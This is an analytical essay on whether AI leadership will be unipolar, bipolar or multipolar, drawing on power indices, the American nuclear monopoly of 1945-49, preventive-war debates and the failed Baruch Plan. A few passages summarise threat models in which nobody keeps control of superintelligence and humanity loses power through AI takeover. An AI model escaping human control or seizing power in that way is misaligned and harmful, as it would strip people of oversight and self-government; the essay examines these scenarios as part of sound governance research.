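# Historical hegemony, nuclear monopoly and balance-of-power systems as precedents for AI polarity

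## What polarity means and what a precedent can show

Polarity is the number of actors in an international system whose power is far above that of the rest. A system with one such actor is unipolar, a system with two is bipolar, and a system with several is multipolar. Political scientists have disagreed for decades about which is safest. Kenneth Waltz argued for two great powers, because each watches the other closely and responds at once to any shift. William Wohlforth argued for one, because no rival can hope to win a contest against it. Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer preferred several. People now disagree about whether one power, two or many should lead in advanced artificial intelligence, and every side appeals to history. They usually cite the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 and the Cold War that followed, but also British sea power in the nineteenth century, the great-power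 conferences after Napoleon and the outbreak of war in 1914.

Polarity is only a count of the major powers and doesn't describe how they use their strength. A leading power is a hegemon only if it also sets and enforces rules for others. The United States had an enormous economy by 1900 but left London largely in charge of international finance. After 1945 it took the lead in writing the monetary and trade rules of the non-communist world, although the system was bipolar. Hegemony over part of the world is therefore compatible with bipolarity.

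Writers switch between two meanings of "balance of power." It can mean a distribution of power in which no state can dominate, or a tendency of states to combine against one that might, as Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria combined against Napoleon in 1813. A balance can arise without any agreement, but in a concert, great powers agree to settle disputes by regular consultation and not to make unilateral gains at each other's expense. The same four states ran a concert in Europe after 1815 and soon admitted France.

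### How scholars count power

Counting poles requires a measure of power. The most familiar is the Composite Index of National Capability from the Correlates of War Project, a long-running academic collection of data on states and their wars. *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, the current edition of the data, covers 1816 to 2022 and six resources: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military expenditure.

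The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) sets out the calculation. For a given year, add up each resource across all states. Divide a state's own amount by that total to get its share. A state with 300,000 soldiers in a world with 20 million has a share of 0.015. Then average the state's six shares, giving each the same weight. The documentation's example is a state with shares of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.076:

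(0.01 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.076) ÷ 6 = 0.186 ÷ 6 = 0.031

The state holds about 3.1 per cent of the world's measured capabilities. About two-fifths of its score comes from a single resource, but a state with exactly 3.1 per cent of every measured resource would score the same. The index can therefore give the same score to a country with a huge army and little industry as to one with a bit of each.

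Its makers define power as the ability to exercise and resist influence, and treat material capability as only one ingredient. They left out geography because its effect depends on which two states are being compared. They also left out political institutions and the competence of national security officials, because these affect how well a state uses its resources but are not resources themselves. They did not set out to build the best predictor of who wins wars or crises.

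Beckley, in *The Power of Nations*, objects more damagingly that population and GDP are gross figures, and a country must spend much of what it has on feeding, policing and defending its own people. He proposes subtracting a country's liabilities from its assets and comparing what remains. Nineteenth-century China shows why this matters, because it had the world's largest economy and army for most of the century but lost territory and sovereign rights to far smaller states. The same distortion appears in the index for 2007, which scored China at about 0.199 and the United States at about 0.142, when few observers would have called China the stronger power. Tellis (2000), in *Measuring national power in the postindustrial age*, raised similar doubts about the older indices, some of which had classed the Soviet Union and Iraq as relatively significant powers before 1991, when the Soviet Union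 dissolved and an American-led coalition routed Iraq's army.

The index has two further limitations that matter for AI. First, it does not measure technology directly. Nuclear weapons raise a state's score only through the money and personnel they require, so the American monopoly of the late 1940s barely shows up. A lead in computer chips today barely shows up either. Second, the index ranks states but sets no cut-off, so someone still has to decide how large a gap makes a state a pole.

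### What a pole could be in AI

Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes the AI world as currently bipolar. His *The AI Balance of Power* reports that the United States had forty notable models in 2024, China fifteen and Europe three. In May 2025 the United States held about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of how much work the linked specialised chips used to train and run AI models can do together, and China held about 15 per cent. These figures are old for a fast-moving field, but they illustrate the cut-off problem well. Both countries look dominant from Brussels or Delhi, but the United States had five times China's share of computing performance, so one could as easily call the system unipolar.

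The figures also rest on the assumption that the poles are states, and Segal himself doubts that this is the whole picture. He treats the leading laboratories as geopolitical actors in their own right. The US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. In a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons that ran from late 2025 into early 2026, the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk even as American forces were using its model in operations in Iran. The government could punish the firm but also needed its product, so it is unclear which of them was the pole. In China, Segal sees little doubt that the Communist Party is in command. The same count could therefore identify the state as the pole in China without settling who holds that position in the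 United States.

A third candidate is the AI system itself. That possibility depends on decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. The older literature on polarity has no exact counterpart to this concept. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sets out the reasoning of those who expect such a lead. They expect AI systems first to become able to do most AI research. Progress then depends on the quality of those systems, so the leader improves faster than its rivals. The leader uses this progress to develop new weapons and defences, perhaps including cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation. It can then easily neutralise its opponents and stop their AI programmes for good.

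Amadori and colleagues call this the dominance doctrine and describe two others. In the extinction doctrine, the technology advances about as fast, but nobody keeps control of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field), and humanity dies out or permanently loses power. In the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work without giving anyone the means to prevail over all others. The doctrines differ mainly on whether a lead in AI helps the leader extend it, and on whether people can control what they build. Historical precedent can help with the first question, because we can study why past leads grew or shrank. It can help much less with the second, because battleships and bombs have no aims of their own.

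Decisive strategic advantage is also a far stronger condition than unipolarity. The United States had no equal after 1991, yet Russia kept enough nuclear weapons to destroy it. Some writers on AI blur the distinction. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online forum post, calls an outcome unipolar if a single nation gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control the future, and multipolar if no nation holds such an advantage for the rest of the century. It therefore classifies a single AI project under joint international control as "multipolar", though counting AI projects would make the outcome unipolar.

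The post gives a two-thirds chance that a leading project tries for the unipolar outcome and a one-in-four chance that it then avoids catastrophe, for a combined probability of about 17 per cent. It gives a one-third chance that the project tries for the multipolar outcome and a three-in-four chance that it then avoids catastrophe, for a combined 25 per cent. The remaining 58 per cent is existential catastrophe, chiefly through AI takeover. These inputs are one person's guesses, but they show how much the case for or against a single leader can depend on the assumed risk of racing to become it. Comparisons of finished unipolar and multipolar systems leave that risk out.

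### Two tests for any configuration

An arrangement of power can succeed or fail on two separate tests. The first is whether the major powers avoided war with one another. The second is whether the strongest power was restrained in how it treated others, whether by rivals, rules it had accepted, what it stood to lose by acting, or its own voters.

The answers often differ. The United States fought no other major power in the two decades after 1991, and in 2003 it invaded Iraq over the objections of France, Germany and Russia. In July 1914 no European state was strong enough to dictate to all the rest, yet war broke out. During the Cold War the two superpowers avoided a direct war and checked each other along the line between their alliances, but the Soviet Union sent tanks into Budapest in 1956 and Prague in 1968, both on its own side of that line.

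Both tests require judgment. Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea from 1950, so the verdict on the early Cold War depends on whether China already counted as a major power. Restraint is even harder to judge, because the evidence is what did not happen. A strong state may have left its neighbour alone because it feared retaliation, or because it never wanted anything from that neighbour.

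The separation matters for AI because people fear different things. A single dominant power may appeal to someone who mainly worries about a war between the United States and China, but it should alarm someone who mainly worries about a government that nobody can ever remove. Both can cite the same decades of history without getting the facts wrong.

### How much one case can prove

The nuclear case dominates this debate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works that draw on the nuclear domain to advise on AI, found by searching academic databases, preprints and the web. The works fall into four groups by subject: the early years, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at control; strategy between rivals; international institutions and treaties; and domestic safety rules.

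Critics of the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons point to many differences. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms, while AI has uses across the economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium. Private companies build AI, whereas states controlled the early nuclear programmes. No event comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger of AI. Hatz accepts these differences but replies that most uses of the analogy do not depend on close similarity.

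She identifies three such uses. First, the nuclear literature supplies concepts. Hendrycks and co-authors reworked mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each side's ability to sabotage the other's AI projects deters both from a bid for dominance. Second, it supplies warnings. Toby Ord, for instance, documented how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project and concluded that nobody should postpone AI safety work in the hope that secrecy will preserve a lead. Third, it makes bolder options respectable, since an American government committee seriously proposed in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 that an international body should hold a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. Bernard Baruch modified the proposal into the Baruch Plan three months later.

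This is a fair but limited defence of reading nuclear history, because a concept borrowed from deterrence theory helps a writer state a claim about AI precisely but does not make the claim true. Warnings drawn from that history also need different kinds of support. Arguing that a failed nuclear policy would fail again for AI requires the two cases to share whatever caused the failure, while arguing that a successful one would not transfer requires them to differ in whatever caused the success. Both arguments depend on a specific cause, so a general judgement about whether AI "is like" the bomb cannot settle either. Writers who simply reject the comparison were also less likely to be in the sample, because Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging a nuclear case or theory, or without recommending anything for AI.

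Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, examine the attempts to govern the atomic bomb between 1943 and 1951. They caution that this period is to some extent a single observation. One large shock to the people making decisions could have changed the result, so the result on its own is poor evidence. They advise readers to look instead at how leaders responded to information, formed beliefs and devised strategy at many moments within the episode. These moments are unevenly documented, because historians have had far less material to work with on the Soviet side than on the American.

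The advice applies well beyond the 1940s, because there has been only one nuclear monopoly, one nuclear stand-off between two superpowers and one period of American primacy. No nuclear war occurred in any of them, but that isn't enough to estimate a reliable probability for the next case. A single case can still conclusively refute a claim that something never happens. For example, the years 1945 to 1949 disprove the claim that a state with sole possession of a decisive weapon will always use it to stop its rivals from catching up, though they don't establish that such a state will usually hold back.

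To draw conclusions about AI from a historical precedent, one has to identify the mechanism that produced the result, list the conditions it needed and ask whether AI meets them. Zaidi and Dafoe, for example, note that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state has a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first attack, because further warheads then add little. They see no obvious plateau of that kind for AI. If they are right, two AI rivals could each still fear falling behind long after two nuclear rivals would have had enough weapons to deter each other.

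## What the American nuclear monopoly could and could not achieve

From August 1945 until 29 August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. This monopoly did not let it dictate to the Soviet Union, though if any technological monopoly could have done so, this one should have. In those four years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy and built its own bomb. American leaders had far less usable force than outsiders supposed, and they wanted things from Stalin that threatening to bomb Soviet cities was poorly suited to getting.

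### A handful of bombs

Two published counts of the American stockpile differ, but both are small. The lower count comes from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, and the higher from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. The last column shows how many bombs military planners thought they needed.

| Year | Bombs held, lower count | Bombs held, higher count | Bombs wanted |
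|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | – |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 196 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | about 400 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | – |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 133 |

In the lower count, the stockpile grew from 50 bombs in 1948 to 170 in 1949, with 123 built and three retired. Some of the new bombs were therefore almost certainly built after the Soviet test. Planners in 1946 had no reliable stockpile figures and wrongly assumed they would have plenty of bombs.

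The usable arsenal was smaller than even these numbers. In 1946 technical trouble threatened to close part of the Hanford works, which made the plutonium. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) describes how Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned the true state of the arsenal in 1947. The armed forces lacked the parts for the four hundred bombs they wanted and the teams to assemble the few they had. Supply improved after a new design, tested in the spring of 1948, got 75 per cent more explosive yield from the same material.

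Delivering the bombs was no easier. Each weighed around 10,000 pounds, so only the largest bombers could carry one. The B-29 could not fly from American soil to the Soviet Union and back, and practical air refuelling did not yet exist, so the Air Force needed bases in other countries, above all Britain. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012) reports that the first joint plan, in 1946, accepted the loss of up to 35 per cent of the attacking force.

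The plans also conceded most of Europe at the start of the war. Pincher, the next plan, assumed that 113 Soviet divisions and 84 from Soviet satellites would face 17 Western ones. Under Halfmoon, in 1948, the Western armies would retreat to the Rhine and then leave through French and Italian ports. Trojan, which succeeded it in early 1949, assigned 133 atomic bombs to 70 industrial centres, including eight for Moscow and seven for Leningrad. The first 25 would fall on the ninth day of the war.

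James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, doubted that bombing alone could win a war against the Soviet Union. In October 1948 he asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff what the atomic attack in their current war plans would achieve. Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949) assessed one of those plans, Trojan, the following May in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, assuming that every bomb would reach its target. They expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, though not permanently, and to kill as many as 2.7 million people. They did not expect it to bring surrender or weaken the leadership's control, and they thought it would make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight. The Red Army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East, but would slow as its fuel ran out. The committee nevertheless favoured using the bomb early,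 because nothing else could do serious damage so fast.

Its starting assumption, that American bombers would get through, was disputed. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, said they would. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the chief of naval operations, objected that the Air Force knew too little about Soviet defences to say so. The two services were competing for the same budget, so neither man was neutral. Even if Vandenberg was right, a president who threatened atomic war in 1948 was threatening to start a long war in which the Red Army would probably occupy Paris.

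### Atomic diplomacy

Some American officials hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with, without anyone having to threaten to use it. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, expected this when he went to the London meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945. Vyacheslav Molotov, his Soviet counterpart, asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. Byrnes joked that he would pull it out if Molotov kept stalling. The ministers quarrelled over the new governments of Romania and Bulgaria and over who should help draft the peace treaties, and the meeting ended in early October without an agreement.

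*Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway's history of the Soviet nuclear programme, explains Molotov's behaviour. Stalin expected Washington to use the bomb as leverage for concessions, but did not expect an attack soon. He reasoned that giving way once would invite more pressure, so he ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb and told his diplomats to show no sign of fear. Holloway judges that the American bomb probably made Stalin more careful about using force and less willing to compromise.

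Iran in 1946 looks more like a success. Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran after the agreed deadline of 2 March, the United States backed Iran's complaint to the United Nations Security Council, and the troops left by May. Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. The Iranian prime minister had meanwhile offered Moscow an oil concession, which his parliament refused to ratify the following year. Stalin may have thought about the bomb when he withdrew, but he also believed he would get the oil concession in return.

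In February 1948 the Communist Party took control of Czechoslovakia's government through the police, the unions and pressure on the president, without a Soviet invasion. The United States had no obvious act to threaten retaliation against, and it only protested.

The Berlin blockade, from June 1948 to May 1949, was a more direct contest. The Soviet Union cut the land routes to the western sectors of the city, and the United States and Britain supplied them by air. In July 1948 Washington sent about sixty B-29s to Britain and let the press assume they could carry atomic bombs, although none had the necessary modifications. Stalin continued the blockade for another ten months, until the airlift had supplied the city through the winter. He never ordered his forces to shoot down the transports, and the bomb may help to explain why neither side fired. The airlift is a better explanation than the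 bomb for his decision to end the blockade.

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which a state used a military threat to make another change its behaviour. Threats from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that such a threat works best when the state making it could seize what it wants, or could carry out the threat with little harm to itself. The United States could not have occupied Bucharest with atomic bombs, and dropping them there would have lost it allies, damaged its reputation and perhaps started a world war.

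Their data omit governments that gave way before anyone threatened them. Their explanation still fits the late 1940s well, and it is the part worth applying to AI. An AI lead that let its holder quietly shut down a rival's power grid or missile force would support a threat that is much easier to carry out than an atomic one. AI might not be scarce as early atomic bombs were either, because a trained model can be copied onto as many suitable computers as its owner has. Anyone who expects an AI monopoly to be as weak as the atomic one has to show that these differences won't matter.

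### Did the bomb protect Western Europe?

A state can also use a weapon to deter a rival from acting, which is usually easier than forcing it to undo something. Winston Churchill claimed in 1949 that only the American bomb had kept Europe from falling under communist rule. The balance of ground forces gives the claim some weight, since the West had very little else that could stop a Soviet advance.

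Stalin's conduct offers a little evidence that the American monopoly restrained the Soviet Union. Drawing on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, note that before 1949 the Soviet Union consolidated its position in eastern Europe but was careful not to provoke an American attack. Once it had its own bomb it became bolder, and in 1950 Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South. The comparison is suggestive at best, because between the two periods the communists also won the civil war in China and American troops left South Korea, and either event could have encouraged him.

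The American monopoly deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe only if Stalin would otherwise have launched one, and historians have found no plan from these years for an unprovoked conquest. The Soviet Union had lost around 27 million people in the war with Germany, and Stalin also had to reckon with American industry, which had just helped arm the Allies. The monopoly probably reinforced the caution he already had good reason to feel. It also reassured West European governments, which helped them stand firm over Berlin. But it did not remove Soviet power where the Red Army or a local communist party had already established it.

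### The case for striking first

The monopoly gave the United States little leverage and was bound to end, so one option was to fight before it did. In a private note of June 1946, Truman imagined getting plenty of bombs, dropping one on Stalin and setting up "a free world." He was venting, but others made the argument seriously. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country had made much progress.

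Air commanders kept returning to the idea of preventive war, usually under another name. General George Kenney, the first head of Strategic Air Command, wrote to Vandenberg that striking first "would not be a preventive war, because we are already at war." His successor, Curtis LeMay, told a commanders' conference that the country did not have to take the first blow. He added that he did not mean attacking Russia the next day, and compared his position to swinging at a man whose bat is already on its way down. LeMay's comparison describes pre-emption, an attack on an enemy who is about to strike, whereas a preventive war is fought against an enemy who may have no plan to strike.

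The best-known civilian advocate was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a leader of the British campaign for nuclear disarmament. After 1945 he argued that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy, and threaten war if it refused. When newspapers reported his November 1948 speech at Westminster School as a call to attack, he protested that they had misrepresented him. In a 1959 BBC interview he accepted that he had favoured such a policy. He said he had expected the Soviet government to give way, but that nobody should make a threat without being ready to carry it out. Scholars still disagree about whether this amounts to advocating preventive war. The distinction matters less than it seems to, because Stalin's conduct at London suggests that he would have defied the threat.

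Historians give two main reasons why the United States did not attack. First, it lacked the means. It had sent most of its army home, had too few bombs for the targets, and did not know where the main Soviet atomic plants were, so it could not destroy the programme with a limited raid. Second, George Quester and Scott Silverstone argue that American leaders thought an unprovoked attack on millions of civilians was wrong, or at least believed that the public would never support it.

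The first reason, weakness, explains why the United States could not fight in 1948, but Quester also asks why the government had chosen to stay weak. After the Soviet test and the outbreak of the Korean War, the country built up its forces and arsenal within about two years, and it could have done the same between 1946 and 1948.

### When preventive war pays

Bas and Coe's answer is that American leaders thought they had time. They derive it from a formal model of two states, A and B, bargaining over something both want. A already has a new weapon and B is trying to get it. The root of the trouble is a commitment problem: B can't credibly promise that it will not demand more once it is armed. B can try to buy A off by conceding everything in the meantime. If even that is not enough, A attacks. This happens when

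p10 − cA + K(p10 − p11) > 1 + K(cA + cB), where K = δλ ÷ (1 − δ)

The terms are as follows:

- p10 is A's chance of winning a war while it alone has the weapon, and p11 is its chance once both have it.
- cA and cB are the costs of war to each side in every period, measured as shares of the prize, which is worth 1 per period.
- λ is the chance that B acquires the weapon in the next period.
- δ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the value that both sides place on a payoff next period compared with the same payoff now.

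Moving the terms around makes the condition easier to read:

K × [(p10 − p11) − (cA + cB)] > 1 − (p10 − cA)

The right-hand side is what A immediately gives up by fighting instead of accepting B's largest concession. The square brackets on the left contain the advantage A would lose to B's weapon, minus the total cost of war. K is the weight on this difference, and it is larger when the loss is likely to come soon and when A cares more about the future. If the total cost of war exceeds the advantage, A never attacks, however close B is to getting the weapon.

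As a purely illustrative example, suppose that a period is a year, p10 is 0.9, p11 is 0.5, each side's cost is 0.1 and δ is 0.9, so that K is 9 times λ. If B has a 20 per cent chance of getting the weapon next year, K is 1.8. The left side is then 1.8 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.36 and the right side is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so A attacks. If B's chance is only 5 per cent, K falls to 0.45 and the left side to 0.09, so A does not attack. The two sides are equal when the chance is about 11 per cent.

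If p10 is instead 0.7 and everything else stays the same, the advantage at stake is 0.2, exactly the total cost of war. The left side is then zero for any λ, so A stays at peace even if B is certain to succeed next year. The Harmon committee's findings point towards this second case, since an attack that would have left the Soviet leadership in power and the Red Army advancing offered far less than a nine-in-ten chance of victory.

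In another version of the model, B's chance of success rises as its programme advances. A then has a reason to delay war, and preparation for it, until B seems close to success, but B may succeed earlier than A expects. B can improve its odds by hiding its progress, as the Soviet Union did. On this reading, Washington stayed unprepared in the late 1940s because it expected several more years of monopoly.

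Bas and Coe concede that their model can't show whether this expectation was necessary, or whether the toll of a war and the moral objections to it would have been enough by themselves. Later events suggest they might have been. In April 1950, when the monopoly had ended but the Soviet arsenal was still tiny, the strategy paper NSC-68 considered a surprise attack and rejected it, partly because it would probably not force surrender and partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. By 1953 the United States had 1,169 bombs, and planners offered President Eisenhower preventive war as one of three options. He remarked that there weren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets. Because any attack by then risked some atomic retaliation, these later refusals are imperfect evidence about the monopoly years, but they make it hard to believe that a correct forecast in 1947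 would have led to war.

### The test that came early

The Central Intelligence Agency's forecast of the first Soviet bomb was about four years too late. In a December 1947 memorandum, quoted in the left-wing newspaper People's World, the agency judged a Soviet bomb doubtful before 1953 and almost impossible before 1951. It later accepted mid-1950 as the earliest possible date but still considered mid-1953 the most likely.

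American analysts had very little information from inside the Soviet Union, and did not know how thoroughly Soviet spies had penetrated their own laboratories. Some also wrongly believed that the United States had cornered the supply of uranium. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, reports that the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war, but that low-grade ore is too common for anyone to monopolise. The Soviet Union had also seized uranium in Germany, and the head of its programme later said that this allowed its first plutonium reactor to start about a year earlier.

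The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. It had waited to test until it had enough material for further bombs, so that it would not be defenceless if the Americans found out. On 3 September an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska picked up unusual radioactivity on its filter papers, and other aircraft then tracked the cloud. The radioactive elements from an atomic explosion decay at different known rates, so chemists could use their proportions in the samples to date the blast to the last days of August. On 20 September the Central Intelligence Agency still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb in a memorandum. Truman announced the Soviet explosion to the public three days later.

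## Why the Baruch Plan failed to put the bomb under international control

In June 1946 the United States offered to dispose of its atomic bombs, provided that an international authority first took control of atomic energy everywhere, including in the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union replied with a counter-offer that Washington could not accept, and by the end of the year the negotiations had failed. Stalin's ambitions, American half-heartedness and the plan's terms all contributed. But any plan would have had to get two distrustful governments through a transition in which one could badly cheat the other, and nobody found a way to do that.

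### From Bohr's appeals to an American plan

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on controlling it, because he expected an arms race if they didn't. His memorandum of July 1944 asked for a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but didn't explain how anyone would check compliance. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that Bohr thought he had made an impact on Roosevelt, but had mainly made the president wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing "mortal crimes."

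Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, at first wanted to trade atomic information for liberal reforms inside the Soviet Union, which Stalin was unlikely to grant. By September 1945 Stimson favoured an agreement in which the Soviet Union would not build a bomb, and the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use its own bombs. He proposed no safeguards, and some of his cabinet colleagues thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb.

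Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, worked out a sequence of steps in November 1945. Countries would first share basic research, then admit inspectors and exchange information about mines and plants. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses last. Byrnes had found that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations, and he took a modified version of the plan to Moscow in December. Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The General Assembly created it in January 1946 and told it to work in stages, with each building the confidence needed for the next.

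### An authority that would own the mines

Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to propose a policy, and the committee passed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, taught the others the physics and did most of the drafting. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first considered the obvious idea, a ban enforced by inspectors, and unanimously rejected it.

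Their technical objection was that making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb are largely the same process. Inspectors would have to work out what a government intended to do with material the treaty allowed it to have. They would also need to know as much as the engineers they were watching, because they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

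The board thought the human problems were worse. By one estimate, a single diffusion plant, which separates out the explosive form of uranium, would need 300 inspectors, and they would have to check people as well as gauges. Few good scientists would want to spend a career looking for evidence of bad faith. A foreign official who questioned a factory manager would be challenging the honesty of the manager's government. And a country that suspected its neighbour of running a secret programme would have a reason to start its own.

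The board therefore proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments. A United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own every uranium and thorium mine and every plant that made bomb material. It would also do research on explosives, partly so that nobody else could get ahead of it. Countries could still run power stations and research reactors under licence, with fuel from the authority. Inspection would become much simpler, because a uranium mine or separation plant run by anyone else would be a violation whatever its purpose.

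International control was feasible in theory because uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, so controlling uranium meant controlling the bomb. The board also proposed that the international authority spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance," so that no country would get all of them if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own soil.

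Two of the board's technical assumptions were weak. It hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by adding a form of uranium or plutonium that would make the fuel useless for bombs and hard to purify again. Other scientists and General Groves soon attacked the idea as impractical, and it never worked. The board also assumed that uranium ore was scarce enough for one authority to own it all. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from the Los Alamos laboratory, notes that by the 1950s prospectors had found too much ore for that.

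### What Baruch changed and what Gromyko offered

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He rewrote parts of it and presented the result to the commission on 14 June 1946.

The United Nations Charter let each of the five permanent members of the Security Council veto action against itself. Baruch's best-known change was to deny violators this protection. In his speech, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for them. He estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate. He also reduced the authority's role in mining and refining, leaving more of that work to private companies.

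Baruch stayed closer to the earlier report on the order of the stages. Acheson's committee had left the timing open, writing that the plan did not require an end to bomb production at the outset or at any specific time. Baruch said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place. He also wanted an early survey of the world's uranium and thorium. The survey would apply to every country, but the Soviet Union would lose more from it, because American officials knew very little about Soviet deposits.

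Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a plan that reversed the Baruch Plan's order by putting disarmament before oversight. All states would ban atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months of the treaty taking effect. Two committees under the Security Council, where the veto would remain, would then organise the exchange of information and monitor compliance. Each government would punish violators under its own laws. Historians generally think that Moscow made the offer for propaganda and did not expect Washington to accept.

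In December, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet abstention amounted to a veto, because the control treaty was chiefly meant to bind the Soviet Union. Talks dragged on until 1949, and the United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952.

### What each side would have held if the other quit

The argument over stages was a commitment problem. Each government might have preferred a working control system to an arms race, but neither could bind itself to finish the process once the other had made its concessions. The table follows the sequence in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and adds Baruch's conditions. The last two columns are inferences from the terms.

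| Stage | United States gives up | Soviet Union gives up | If Washington then quits | If Moscow then quits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | Enough science to explain the plan | Nothing | It has lost a little secrecy | It may have saved up to a year on its own bomb |
| Authority founded, ore surveyed | Most of the remaining science | Secrecy about its mines, then the mines | It keeps its bombs and has a map of Soviet targets | It has more science but still no bomb |
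| Plants transferred | Its plants and industrial know-how | Any plants of its own | It keeps its bombs and can seize the plants on its soil | It can seize a local plant and perhaps build a bomb in a year |
| Bombs disposed of | Its bombs and their design | Nothing more | It can rebuild from experience | It can start building with the design in hand |

Until the plan's last stage, the United States could withdraw and keep its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto." Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, wrote at the time that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and American ignorance of its uranium and thorium. The plan required it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Pravda, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the Americans could go on making bombs for most of the transition.

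The American fear was also reasonable. The United States relied mainly on the bomb to counter the Red Army in Europe, and the plan would not have reduced that army. Under Gromyko's sequence, the United States would have given up its bombs within three months, before anyone had shown that inspectors could find a hidden plant in a closed country as large as the Soviet Union. If the Soviets had then withdrawn from the agreement, they would have kept their army and anything they had built in secret, while the United States would have had to rebuild its arsenal.

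Some invented numbers show how much trust this required. Suppose that a government values a completed agreement at 10, no agreement at 0 and being cheated halfway at −20. If q is the chance that the other side completes the agreement, it should join only when

10q − 20(1 − q) > 0, or q > 2/3

If smaller steps cut the loss from being cheated to 5, the required chance falls to one in three. The natural remedy is therefore to divide concessions into small, matching pieces, but this was hard to do with atomic energy. Once foreign surveyors had mapped a Soviet mine, Moscow could not take the map back. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, describe the general difficulty as a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed targets for its bombers.

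Baruch's punishment clause could not have solved this problem, though it can be read as an attempt to do so by threatening harsher penalties for defection. The only serious penalty for a great power was war, and other countries could declare war without the Security Council's permission. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann all made this point. Baruch had praised the clause so loudly that he could not easily trade it away, and he spent much of the summer of 1946 defending it even though it had almost no strategic value.

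### Who or what was to blame

The strongest explanation is that Stalin wanted a bomb. He was fully committed to building one after August 1945, thought he could catch up or compensate with conventional forces, and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up a Soviet bomb. This recollection is weak evidence by itself, but it fits what Stalin did at the time. The documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* also support this explanation. Stalin and Molotov paid close attention to the Soviet position at the United Nations without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable.

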